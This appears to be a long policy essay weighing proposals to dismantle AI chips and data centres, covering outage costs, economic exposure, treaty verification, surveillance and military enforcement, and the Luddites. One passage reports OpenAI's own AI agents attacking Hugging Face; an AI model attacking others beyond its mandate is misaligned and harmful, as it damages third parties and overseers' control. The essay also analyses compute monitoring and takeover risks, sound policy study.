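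Governments could let hospitals and scientists keep some AI chips, but small exemptions add up. If each of the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States kept two chips, they would have 12,000 in total, and about 8,000 H100s can do 10^26 operations in a year. The chips would be nearly useless for a large training run if they were spread across 6,000 buildings. Exempting one cloud company that processed every hospital's scans would be cheaper, but it would put all the chips in a few buildings under one owner.

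### What happened when computers failed

Three recent failures give some idea of how much people depend on computers. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of those in use. It withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day, and Delta needed about five days to recover. The trade publication Digital Health Insights reports estimates that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5 billion to $10 billion and health care almost $2 billion. It also describes University of California San Diego research that detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. According to the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024),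 affected hospitals switched to "downtime procedures", their plans for working without the usual systems.

On 20 October 2025, two automated programs at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a widely used database. Other Amazon services that relied on the database then failed, and Amazon took about 15 hours to get everything working normally. The failure caused problems for Snapchat, the payment app Venmo, several British banks and owners of some internet-connected beds.

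The third failure began in early March 2026, when Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The outages affected banking, payments, delivery apps and business software, according to Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones so that one can take over from another, but two of the three zones in the Emirates were badly impaired, as Morocco World News reported. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that the usual backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. Amazon first expected repairs to take at least a day. At the end of April it expected them to take several more months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations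 to take months* (2026). Amazon still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

These failures mainly took away ordinary computing, which Krueger wants to keep, so they are more relevant to McQuillan's demand to stop existing data centres. An outage at an AI company is a closer comparison for Krueger's plan. When ChatGPT failed for many users for much of 10 June 2025, people complained and waited, but planes flew and hospitals admitted patients. An outage that long would do more damage now that more companies have built AI into their work.

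Sudden outages also make a planned withdrawal look more disruptive than it would be. CrowdStrike's update stranded passengers who were already at the airport. With two years' notice, an airline could have installed a different system and trained its staff to use it. A hospital could move its records from the cloud to its own servers and practise using paper records in case the servers failed.

But a short outage doesn't show all the harm that a permanent closure would do. People can put off a bank transfer for 15 hours because they know the bank's service will resume. Amazon could also tell its customers in the Gulf to move to other regions. If governments closed large data centres everywhere, companies would have no other region to move to and would have to find ways to work without these centres permanently.

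### The economy's stake in AI

People would also lose money, including many who never use AI. The national accounts don't list AI separately, so economists infer its contribution from spending on computers, software and buildings, as Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) explain in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. These US Federal Reserve economists estimate that such spending accounted for 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley (2026) tried several definitions for the second quarter. Under the broadest, AI accounted for 50% of growth over the past year. Its share was 36% when he counted only computers, software and data centres and subtracted imported hardware. His estimate for 2026 is about a third.

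If AI investment stayed at its present level instead of rising, the American economy would still grow, but about a third more slowly. Dismantling advanced computing would end that investment altogether. Lichtenberg cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that annual AI hardware investment is $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1% of GDP.

Part of that loss would fall on other countries. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that in the third quarter the American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% and investment in computers at 37.4%. But *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) calculates that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added. If American companies stopped buying AI chips, Taiwanese and South Korean factories would lose many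 of the sales.

Share prices would fall before anyone removed a chip from a data centre. In November 2026 the Democrats won the US midterm elections, and investors feared that they would slow the building of data centres. South Korea's main share index lost 5.28% on 5 November (Park, 2026, *KOSPI tumbles as Democrat sweep fuels AI infrastructure concerns*) and another 6.02% the next day (Park, 2026, *Black Friday*). Shares on Wall Street also fell sharply (The Korea Herald, 2026, *Seoul stocks open sharply lower on AI fears after US midterms*). One analyst thought projects already under way were unlikely to face major delays, so the Korean index's 11% fall over two days came mostly from fears about projects that had not yet started.

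In October 2026, 41 companies connected with AI made up 48.68% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026). A dismantling would wipe out less than that, because the list includes eight electricity and other utility companies, and a company like Microsoft would still sell office software. Many people own these shares through pension funds, without choosing to. Bloomberg reviewed more than 70 pension funds and found that they had about 44% of their share investments, or $610 billion, in technology companies, according to *32万亿美元市值背后* (凤凰网, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix.

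People who feel poorer spend less. American households' financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since ChatGPT appeared, and Knightley assumes that households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, or about $500 billion in total. He spreads this over three and a half years, which gives 0.44% of GDP a year. Economists usually treat such figures as extra spending per year, which would make it about 1.5%. Adding the 2.1% for lost investment gives 3.6%, close to the roughly 4% by which the American economy shrank in the 2007–09 recession.

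This rough figure could be wrong in either direction. Imports would absorb some of the fall in investment, and not all the gains in wealth came from AI. On the other hand, technology companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres, so their bankruptcies would also hurt lenders. Krueger's buyouts would protect shareholders and lenders at taxpayers' expense.

The AI Now Institute answers the economic objection differently, arguing that AI companies want to be too big to fail and that public subsidies help to make them so. If so, the economy's dependence on AI is weak evidence that AI is useful, and each further year of investment makes that dependence harder to end. Savers would still lose money if the industry were dismantled, because a pension fund can lose as much on a useless data centre as on a useful one. The institute itself expects the success or failure of the AI boom to affect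 the whole stock market. Baker also warns that the boom could collapse by itself. A fair comparison would therefore weigh the cost of dismantling against a future in which some of this wealth may disappear anyway.

So far the American economy depends more on building AI than on using it. Soto and colleagues found that productivity trends were fairly similar in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Only 2 to 3% of American households pay for AI tools, usually $20 to $30 a month, according to Knightley. This supports Krueger's claim about consumers, although people can also value a free chatbot. The gains from using AI may still be coming, since they were slow to arrive with earlier technologies, and this gives governments that intend to dismantle AI another reason to do it early.

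### Jobs, power and water

Lichtenberg reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that construction work connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. Dismantling would end these jobs, but most would end anyway once the buildings were finished. Many of the workers could build something else. Baker mentions widespread reports that businesses cannot find construction workers, and Rainey says data centres have squeezed out home building. Knightley, however, blames high mortgage rates and house prices for the weakness in housing, so the workers might not find new jobs immediately.

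Goldman also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That count leaves out people whom companies chose not to hire because of AI, and may include cuts that companies blamed on AI to please investors. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Removing AI chips would bring back some of the lost work, though not necessarily to the people who lost it.

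Opponents of AI also object to the harm data centres do to the places where they are built. *10 reasons to resist AI*, from the activist publication Waging Nonviolence, says that a typical AI data centre uses as much energy as 100,000 homes, and that the largest ones under construction will use twenty times as much. Larger centres can use 5 million gallons of water a day, about as much as a city of 50,000 people. In Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood of Memphis, xAI built a data centre powered by gas. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates asthma, rose there by 9% in less than two years. Waging Nonviolence also describes workers in Kenya who earned $2 an hour sorting violent and racist text to help train ChatGPT to avoid it.

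The local harms are the strongest part of this case, because a family in Boxtown breathes the exhaust whether or not AI is useful. The global figures are less reliable. Waging Nonviolence cites an estimate that data centres will use almost 1,050 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, which is between the consumption of Japan and Russia. The International Energy Agency estimated about 415 for 2024, so consumption would have to reach two and a half times that level in two years. Both figures cover all data centres, including those that run email and banking, so removing AI chips would save only part of that electricity. Closing the advanced fabs as well would offset some of the saving, because companies would replace worn-out servers with less efficient ones.

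Regulators could reduce many of these harms without dismantling anything. They could require cleaner generators or cooling systems that reuse water, and set minimum pay for data workers. Supporters of dismantling reply that companies this powerful will weaken such rules.

### The human cost of ending industrial technology

Losses of a few percent of GDP would be trivial compared with the consequences of what Anti-Tech Resistance wants. The world had about a billion people in 1800, before most farming depended on industry, and has more than eight billion now. Nitrogen fertiliser, which factories make from natural gas and air, helps grow the food that roughly half of today's population eats. Without industry, farmers would also lose tractors, diesel and electric pumps, and nobody could breed enough horses and oxen to replace them in time. Lorries would stop carrying food to the towns and cities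 where more than half the world's people live.

People could make up some of the shortage by eating crops now used for animal feed and fuel. They would also still know about crop rotation and germs, so the land might support more people than it did in 1800. But even if it could feed four billion, another four billion or so would starve or have to flee to wherever food remained, and fighting over land would probably add to the deaths. The population could decline through fewer births over several generations, but a revolution that made one industrial system after another fail would not take that long.

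Modern medicine would disappear at about the same time. About nine million people have type 1 diabetes, and most would die within weeks or months of running out of insulin. Patients on dialysis would die sooner. Antibiotics, vaccines and safe blood transfusions all need factories and refrigeration. Before industrialisation, nearly half of all children died before adulthood, while today about 4% die before the age of five. Handwashing and boiling water would prevent some child deaths, but a return to anything near the old rate would kill tens of millions of children a year, even in a smaller population.

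In his manifesto, Kaczynski accepted that a sudden breakdown would kill many people, because the world could no longer feed itself without advanced technology, and that even a gradual one would involve great suffering. He replied that freedom and dignity mattered more than a long life or avoiding pain. He also argued that the system would probably break down anyway, and that the disaster would be worse if the system had grown larger by then. The American writer Derrick Jensen argues similarly in Endgame (2006) that the longer people wait for civilisation to crash, the worse the crash will be.

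Someone can make the choice in the first reply for himself, but hardly for billions of others, most of whom would refuse. The second reply holds only if there is reason to think that collapse is nearly certain and that waiting would greatly increase the number of deaths. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at a little over ten billion in the 2080s, about a quarter more than today. That increase is too small to justify causing billions of deaths now, unless a later collapse would also leave the planet unable to support the survivors. Kaczynski came to believe that it would, but his forecast rests on the same general theory of competition as the rest of his argument.

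Degrowth writers would try to avoid this outcome by deciding which uses are essential and shrinking the others in stages, so that supplies of food and medicine continued. Joel Millward-Hopkins, Julia Steinberger and colleagues modelled such an economy in 2020. They calculated that the world in 2050 could provide everyone with food, housing, health care and schooling using about as much energy as it did in the 1960s, with three times as many people. Their list of basic needs includes phones, computers and data centres. The model assumes nearly equal consumption and the best available technology everywhere, so it estimates what is physically possible but doesn't show how any country would achieve it.

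For AI, this approach would mean shutting down systems that target advertisements long before those that plan radiotherapy. It would also mean finding replacements first, as Girard and colleagues recommend. This would protect patients far better than a sudden removal, but somebody would have to decide which systems are essential, and companies would argue for their own products. A slow withdrawal would also leave many chips running for years while AI methods improve, which would worry people who fear superintelligence. Governments could reduce that risk by breaking up the largest groups of chips first and leaving hospitals until last.

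## International agreement, enforcement and surveillance

A government that dismantled its AI industry would bear the losses whether or not other countries followed. If they didn't, its citizens could still face dangerous AI built elsewhere. For this reason, Krueger wants a serious international commitment, with ways for each country to check on the others.

### When one company stops

In November 2026, Anthropic took the far milder step of delaying pretraining, usually the largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to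 three days. Lifland himself thinks the true delay is slightly longer, but Anthropic continued its research in the meantime.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless called the delay "very substantial" in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He pointed out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Both men could be right, because Anthropic might lose much of its lead in six weeks while AI as a whole is hardly delayed. This is why companies are reluctant to stop alone.

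Closing Anthropic permanently might not achieve much more, because Google and Amazon could rent its chips to someone else. A rule that applies to every new model works better than a single pause. Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new model to develop stronger ones. Lifland projects that such a wait, if it stayed in force while AI took over more of the research, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

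A country or company that stops alone might still persuade others to stop. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail. Earlier in 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its ability to hack, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute. The result was modest, but a government may take a company's warning more seriously if the company gives up sales.

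OpenAI also paused model training that summer, after its own AI agents attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao as saying that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". None of these people was asking for dismantling, but they faced the adoption dilemma that Kaczynski and Polak describe.

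### When one country stops

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues present a treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next contender would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time others would need to reach the American level, and superintelligence might still be some way off at that point.

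In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He does want to slow its development, and had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he considers an international agreement probably necessary.

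The six-month estimate assumes that China can still get chips. Krueger's supporters can reply that the United States and its allies control most of the chokepoints in chip production. If those countries closed their fabs and stopped supplying chipmaking machines, China would take the lead but probably advance much more slowly than America does now.

Shutting down advanced chipmaking would still require several governments to cooperate. Taiwan, for example, might refuse to close TSMC, because many Taiwanese believe that the world's need for their chips helps protect them from invasion. The United States could put pressure on its allies, since ASML's machines contain American technology, but it would have to be willing to damage those alliances.

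Some opponents of data centres deny that the United States is in an AI race with China. An opinion article on the progressive news site Common Dreams argues that American companies want artificial general intelligence, while China mainly wants robots and other products with AI built in. If so, China would have less reason to take advantage of an American withdrawal. But the article generalises about a whole country. Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence, and DeepSeek has long described general intelligence as its goal. Chinese developers are also only months behind, whatever their government's priorities. More convincingly, the article argues that politicians use the race to dismiss unrelated questions about water, electricity and pollution.

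In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI" because President Trump dislikes the usual term.

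At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could hold AI back, while Xi Jinping called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). AI chips and export controls were among the disputes left unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The two leaders' positions on AI support Krueger's view that the United States is the main obstacle. However, Xi can call for coordination more easily because China is behind and would lose less from a joint slowdown.

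### What an agreement would need

Scher and colleagues give the most detailed account of how an agreement could work. The treaty they propose would keep existing chips running under supervision, but an agreement to dismantle them would need most of the same provisions.

The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. This is strict, since DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, at a declared site. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a group small enough to escape supervision could hardly break the training limit.

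Inspectors would visit the declared sites and at first would need continuous access to the chips. A register would cover both existing and new chips. Scher and colleagues think voluntary schemes, such as Krueger's buyback, would not give enough assurance, because China and America would each suspect the other of hiding chips. Intelligence agencies and police would therefore also look for hidden chips, using sales records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers.

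Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and eventually other action to disrupt their projects. Those that refused to join would be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. Members would also get access to AI for permitted uses, which would give smaller countries a reason to sign.

The United States and China would run the arrangement through an Executive Council. All its main decisions would need the agreement of both countries, and either could veto the technical staff. This may be the only structure the two would accept, but it could paralyse the council if either country were suspected of breaking the agreement.

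| | If chips stay under supervision | If governments dismantle them |
|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | Data centres stay open for permitted work | Data centres close, apart from any exemptions |
| Inspection | Inspectors check what the chips are doing, indefinitely | Inspectors watch the destruction, then look for new sites |
| Chip register | Tracks each chip through its working life | Confirms that each chip has gone |
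| Penalties | Have to work quickly, because a cheat already has the chips | Have years to work, because a cheat must rebuild first |
| States that refuse | Get no chips or chipmaking equipment | Get none either, but may have their own fabs |

The best argument for dismantling is that it would leave more time to penalize a country that broke the agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that such a country might need a decade or more if it first had to replace the chips and the supply chain. They still prefer to keep the chips, because they want to preserve today's safe uses of AI and think strong inspection would be enough.

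None of this would work unless the main countries signed. The Internet Governance Project (2026) has tried to create an international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. It says the obstacle was that rival states were unwilling to commit, especially if they had to share data or risk losing an advantage, and not that anyone struggled to work out what to do. An AI treaty would require states to do both. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not yet exist, and propose starting with measures that build confidence. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could be one of these, though it is far more limited than a chip register.

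### Whether dismantling avoids mass surveillance

Krueger presents his plan as a way to escape a choice between letting terrorists use AI to make biological weapons and letting governments spy on everyone. But a ban also has to last, and that may require spying too. The argument goes like this:

1. As AI methods improve, dangerous AI takes less and less hardware to build.
2. If nothing changes, small groups will eventually be able to build it on ordinary equipment.
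3. Governments could then prevent a catastrophe only by watching nearly everyone.
4. Removing AI chips early leaves few people able to build dangerous AI, so governments have few people to watch.
5. But some hardware remains, and methods go on improving.
6. In the end governments must either watch nearly everyone anyway or let the ban fail.

The third step assumes that defence won't work. If vaccines, secure software and well-protected laboratories made dangerous AI less harmful, governments might not need to stop every attempt to build it. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because some attacks may always be cheaper than defending against them, and even defences that would eventually work may arrive too late. Defence looks even less promising against superintelligence.

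In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. One of them might be black, meaning a technology that would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world became much better at policing individuals and getting states to cooperate. He called giving up technology in general "exceedingly unpromising". It would require inventors everywhere to stop, and he thought permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe.

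Bostrom did support holding back particularly dangerous inventions. One of his examples is enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bombs easier to build while making electricity only slightly cheaper. He wrote that the world would ideally want technology in this area to go backwards, though he doubted that it could. Krueger's plan would make one technology go backwards and leave most others alone, so Bostrom's rejection of general relinquishment is not an argument against it.

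Nick Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of danger. In the first, almost anyone can cause mass destruction, so states need the ability to stop every attempt. His extreme example is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones while software looks for suspicious behaviour. He calculated that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. In the second, only a few powerful states or organisations can cause the destruction, but they have strong reasons to take the risk. Watching ordinary citizens does little to prevent this, and the remedy is an agreement among the powerful.

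Training the strongest models still takes a huge data centre, so it currently seems possible to police the development of superintelligence by inspecting data centres, without watching citizens. If better methods brought the same ability within reach of a home computer, enforcement would require watching citizens too.

Bostrom did not recommend the collars and said he was offering no overall judgement. He listed ways surveillance and global government could go wrong, including a world government that nobody could ever remove. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

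### The danger of drastic controls

One critic, who advised the American government on export controls for AI chips, thinks strict control of compute could itself cause an irreversible catastrophe. Whoever ran the system would hold enormous power and might use it to make an authoritarian society permanent. The critic thinks this is more likely while democracy is weakening in many countries, and that the result could be worse than extinction.

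Like Klyman and Piliero, the critic thinks AI chips are harder to control than uranium. Inspectors can guard uranium without checking how people use the electricity it generates, but they would have to check what people use the chips for. The critic spent months looking for a technical way to detect only the dangerous uses while preserving everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

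This objection is a serious one for supervised data centres, but it applies less to destroying the chips, because destroyed chips don't need to be inspected. Krueger's plan avoids much of the daily monitoring that Scher and colleagues' plan requires, though exemptions would bring some of it back. A few hospitals and weapons laboratories might then own the only fast computers in the world, which would give the officials who granted the exemptions a great deal of power.

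Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse their treaty. They argue that the present course is worse, because the first people to build a superintelligence that obeyed them might hold unrivalled power, and there could be only one to ten of them. That is a good reply to people who expect superintelligence soon. But someone who thinks it is decades away, or impossible, would be accepting a new system of control to prevent something that might never happen.

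*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers these fears exaggerated. It defends Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project to register AI chips and inspect the factories and data centres that handle them. The United States already regulates potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the same way. Manufacturers and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database. Patients and doctors complain about paperwork and shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14, and few people think that the system has made the country a police state.

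The comparison works for regulation because patients can still get the medicine legally. Dismantling would be closer to the ban on cocaine, which the essay blames for police raids without warning and for the growth of Mexican drug cartels. If AI chips were illegal, determined buyers would turn to smugglers, and police would have more reason to search homes and warehouses. But AI chips are harder to make in secret than cocaine, because they need factories that cost billions of dollars rather than a crop that farmers can hide. Police would mostly be looking for a fixed stock of ageing chips, so the problem should shrink as the chips wore out.

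Krueger answers that governments would only have to watch former chip industry workers, to make sure they weren't starting again. Including TSMC's suppliers and competitors, that would be several hundred thousand people. Officials would have to watch them for decades, though most would have done nothing wrong. That is still less than one person in ten thousand worldwide, so he is right that it falls far short of mass surveillance.

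However, his answer covers only people who might make new chips. Others could use old chips and improve the AI methods, and most of them would never have worked at a chip company. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict AI research and interview researchers. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, so this would add few people to those already under surveillance. But it would extend surveillance from what people build to what they study and publish.

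### How the answer changes with time

Whether governments can leave ordinary people alone depends on how much hardware a dangerous model takes and how fast that amount falls. The limit of 16 H100s in the draft treaty shows how. Governments that wanted to keep the same safety margin would have to lower the limit as methods improved. After t years it would be

N = 16 / e^t

where e is again the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Scher and colleagues use a gain of 3, so the limit would fall to about 5 chips after one year and 2 after two. The table shows when it would reach a single device, counting a gaming card as a sixth of an H100 and an ordinary laptop as roughly a hundredth.

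| Yearly gain in efficiency (e) | One H100 | One gaming card | One laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 years | 11 years | 18 years |
| 3 | 2.5 years | 4 years | 7 years |
| 6 | 1.5 years | 2.5 years | 4 years |

These times are probably too short, because the limit is deliberately cautious. Developers have already trained many models with more than 10^24 operations without losing control of the world. If the dangerous level were 10^26, governments could start with a limit of 1,600 chips, and gaming cards would not become a concern for about 23 years at e = 1.5, or 8 years at e = 3. Cards and laptops also have too little memory for large models, which the formula does not include.

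Dismantling could avoid mass surveillance for perhaps ten or twenty years if it also slowed research a great deal, but for only a few years if it didn't. After that, governments would have to control consumer hardware, rely on defences or give up the ban. *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's online material, gives the short answer "By acting soon", but acting soon would only delay the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares would hope that researchers had learned to control superintelligence by the time the delay ended.

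Astral Codex Ten treats home computers as less of a concern. It cites Plan A's estimate that someone would have to link 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers to train one leading model, which nobody could do secretly. If consumer devices became much more numerous, governments could tax them or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. But the estimate is for 2026, and with methods improving threefold a year, the 5% needed for a model of the same ability would fall to about 0.02% in five years. That is still more than a million machines, so linking them in secret would remain very hard, but it would quickly be getting easier.

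### Enforcement by force

A state that refused to give up its chips might ignore sanctions. In a March 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky argued that if a country outside an international agreement was building a cluster of AI chips, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He was responding to an open letter that asked AI developers to pause for six months, which he considered far too little. He wanted every large cluster shut down, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and all sales of AI chips tracked.

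Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that an American airstrike on China, or a Chinese one on America, would certainly start a war, and that a nuclear exchange could kill billions. It accused Yudkowsky of treating an imaginary danger as worse than a real one. The objection is strong if China stays outside the multinational agreement that Yudkowsky proposed to enforce. If both countries joined, the target would more likely be a weaker state. The headline also describes him as preferring nuclear war, but he wrote of running a risk of one.

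The case for bombing a data centre depends largely on how likely disaster is otherwise. Suppose that an attack lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point but has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills four billion people. On average, the attack then saves 80 million lives and kills 200 million people. If it instead lowers the chance of extinction by 50 points, it saves four billion lives on average. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence, so the second calculation is closer to his view. People who also count the future generations that extinction would prevent might support an attack even in the first case. These numbers are invented, and a government could not reliably estimate the real ones.

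A government might also be wrong about the target, as the United States and Britain were in 2003 when they invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. A large data centre is easy to see from above, but it is hard to tell what it is used for, so a government might bomb one that was running a bank's computers.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence work, also predicts that states would attack each other's AI projects, but it does not propose a worldwide ban. It argues that no major power would let a rival gain permanent dominance through AI, so each would sabotage a project that came too close, starting with spying and cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction",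 after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and suggests that the threat alone could make states hold back. It also proposes building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Deterrence of this kind requires each side to know what would provoke an attack. Nuclear powers can tell whether a missile has landed, but AI improves gradually, and two governments might disagree about whether a new model was advanced enough to justify an attack. A ban on all large AI data centres would set a clearer limit. If a country that broke the ban needed ten years to rebuild the industry, others could try sanctions for much of that time before they considered bombing. Dismantling would therefore reduce the danger of war once it was complete, but the danger would be greatest during the process, when some countries had destroyed their chips and others had not.

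Krueger worries that governments that fail to cooperate now may panic and resort to violence later. An agreement backed by threats could be less dangerous than that, but only if countries joined mainly because they shared the fear. A treaty held together only by its members' willingness to bomb each other would probably not survive its first serious dispute.

### Enforcement without a strong state

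Inspectors, sanctions and airstrikes depend on powerful states, which many critics of AI want to weaken. Among degrowth writers, however, O'Neill and colleagues accept national caps on energy and compute and are open to an international AI institution, and Pueyo wants international markets under democratic control. Both could support a treaty without contradicting themselves, though they might object that two rival superpowers would run it and most of the world's people would have no say.

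McQuillan's position is much harder to combine with a worldwide ban. His councils of workers and residents could keep a data centre out of their own area, and local opposition does have some effect. Common Dreams puts the value of data centre projects defeated and cancelled in 2026 at more than $130 billion. But a council has no authority over the next county or a foreign army. A federation of councils with inspectors and the power to punish members that refused to comply would be very like the centralised state that McQuillan distrusts.

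He could answer that he never promised a ban. Much of the harm that concerns him is local, such as electricity shortages or unfair decisions about benefits, and a town that turns away a data centre or an automated system protects its own residents even if another town accepts it. Decentralised refusal makes sense against these harms but much less sense against superintelligence, because one project anywhere would be enough to endanger every town, including those that had refused.

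Workers, rather than governments, might be able to do some of the enforcing. Unions could use the same chokepoints in the supply chain that governments could. If the engineers at ASML or TSMC refused to work on advanced chips, production would stop without a treaty or a police force. But nearly all of them would have to refuse for decades, while employers and governments could offer very high pay to anyone who came back. Even then, existing chips would keep running until data centre technicians also refused to work.

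Anti-Tech Resistance avoids the problem of enforcement only if industrial society collapses everywhere and cannot recover. Otherwise, stopping a group from rebuilding would require scouts, weapons and people to give orders. The group's neighbours would have to maintain a permanent organisation to suppress technology, and they would be better at it if they kept some technology themselves.

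## Precedents, public support and attempts so far

A ban on AI chips would need less policing if most people wanted it. Governments have given up some harmful technologies with wide public support and little force, but those technologies were easier to replace than AI. The best-known attempt to destroy machines in a growing industry failed, and the government opposed it.

### The Luddites

English knitters began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in March 1811, in the name of an imaginary leader called Ned Ludd. They objected to employers who used knitting frames to make cheap stockings that soon fell apart, hired untrained workers and cut pay. They did not object to the frames themselves, which knitters had used for generations, and they often spared those of employers who paid the usual rates. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, had more reason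 to want the machines gone, because a shearing frame could do the work of several men.

In about a year the knitters destroyed roughly 1,000 of the region's 25,000 frames. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent some 12,000 soldiers, more than Wellington first took to Portugal to fight Napoleon. Defenders of a Yorkshire mill fatally wounded two attackers in April 1812, and later that month croppers shot dead a mill owner, William Horsfall. The authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January. Another series of attacks in the Midlands ended with more hangings in 1817.

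Some employers raised wages for a while, and the lace manufacturer John Heathcoat moved from Loughborough to Devon after attackers wrecked his factory in 1816. But the machines still spread, and the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to more than 1,400 in 1817. By then, about a third of the county's croppers had no work.

Farm labourers had more success in 1830, when they broke hundreds of threshing machines across southern England. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that many farmers did not bring the machines back for years. Threshing machines saved these farmers little, since labourers were cheap and desperate for winter work. AI companies expect to gain far more from their chips, so they would be much keener to replace any that were destroyed.

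### Technologies that governments restricted or gave up

American utilities ordered about 40 nuclear reactors in 1973 alone. Regulators tightened the rules on safety and the environment during the 1970s, and again after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, so reactors took longer to build and cost more. Partly for this reason, and partly because demand for electricity had slowed and interest rates had risen, utilities cancelled more than 100 orders and placed no new ones for about thirty years after 1978. This amounted to an undeclared moratorium on new reactors, but the working ones stayed open, and nuclear power's share of American electricity kept rising until it reached about a fifth. The moratorium ended in 2008, when a utility ordered two reactors for a site in Georgia. They started up in 2023 and 2024, and technology companies now want more reactors to power AI.

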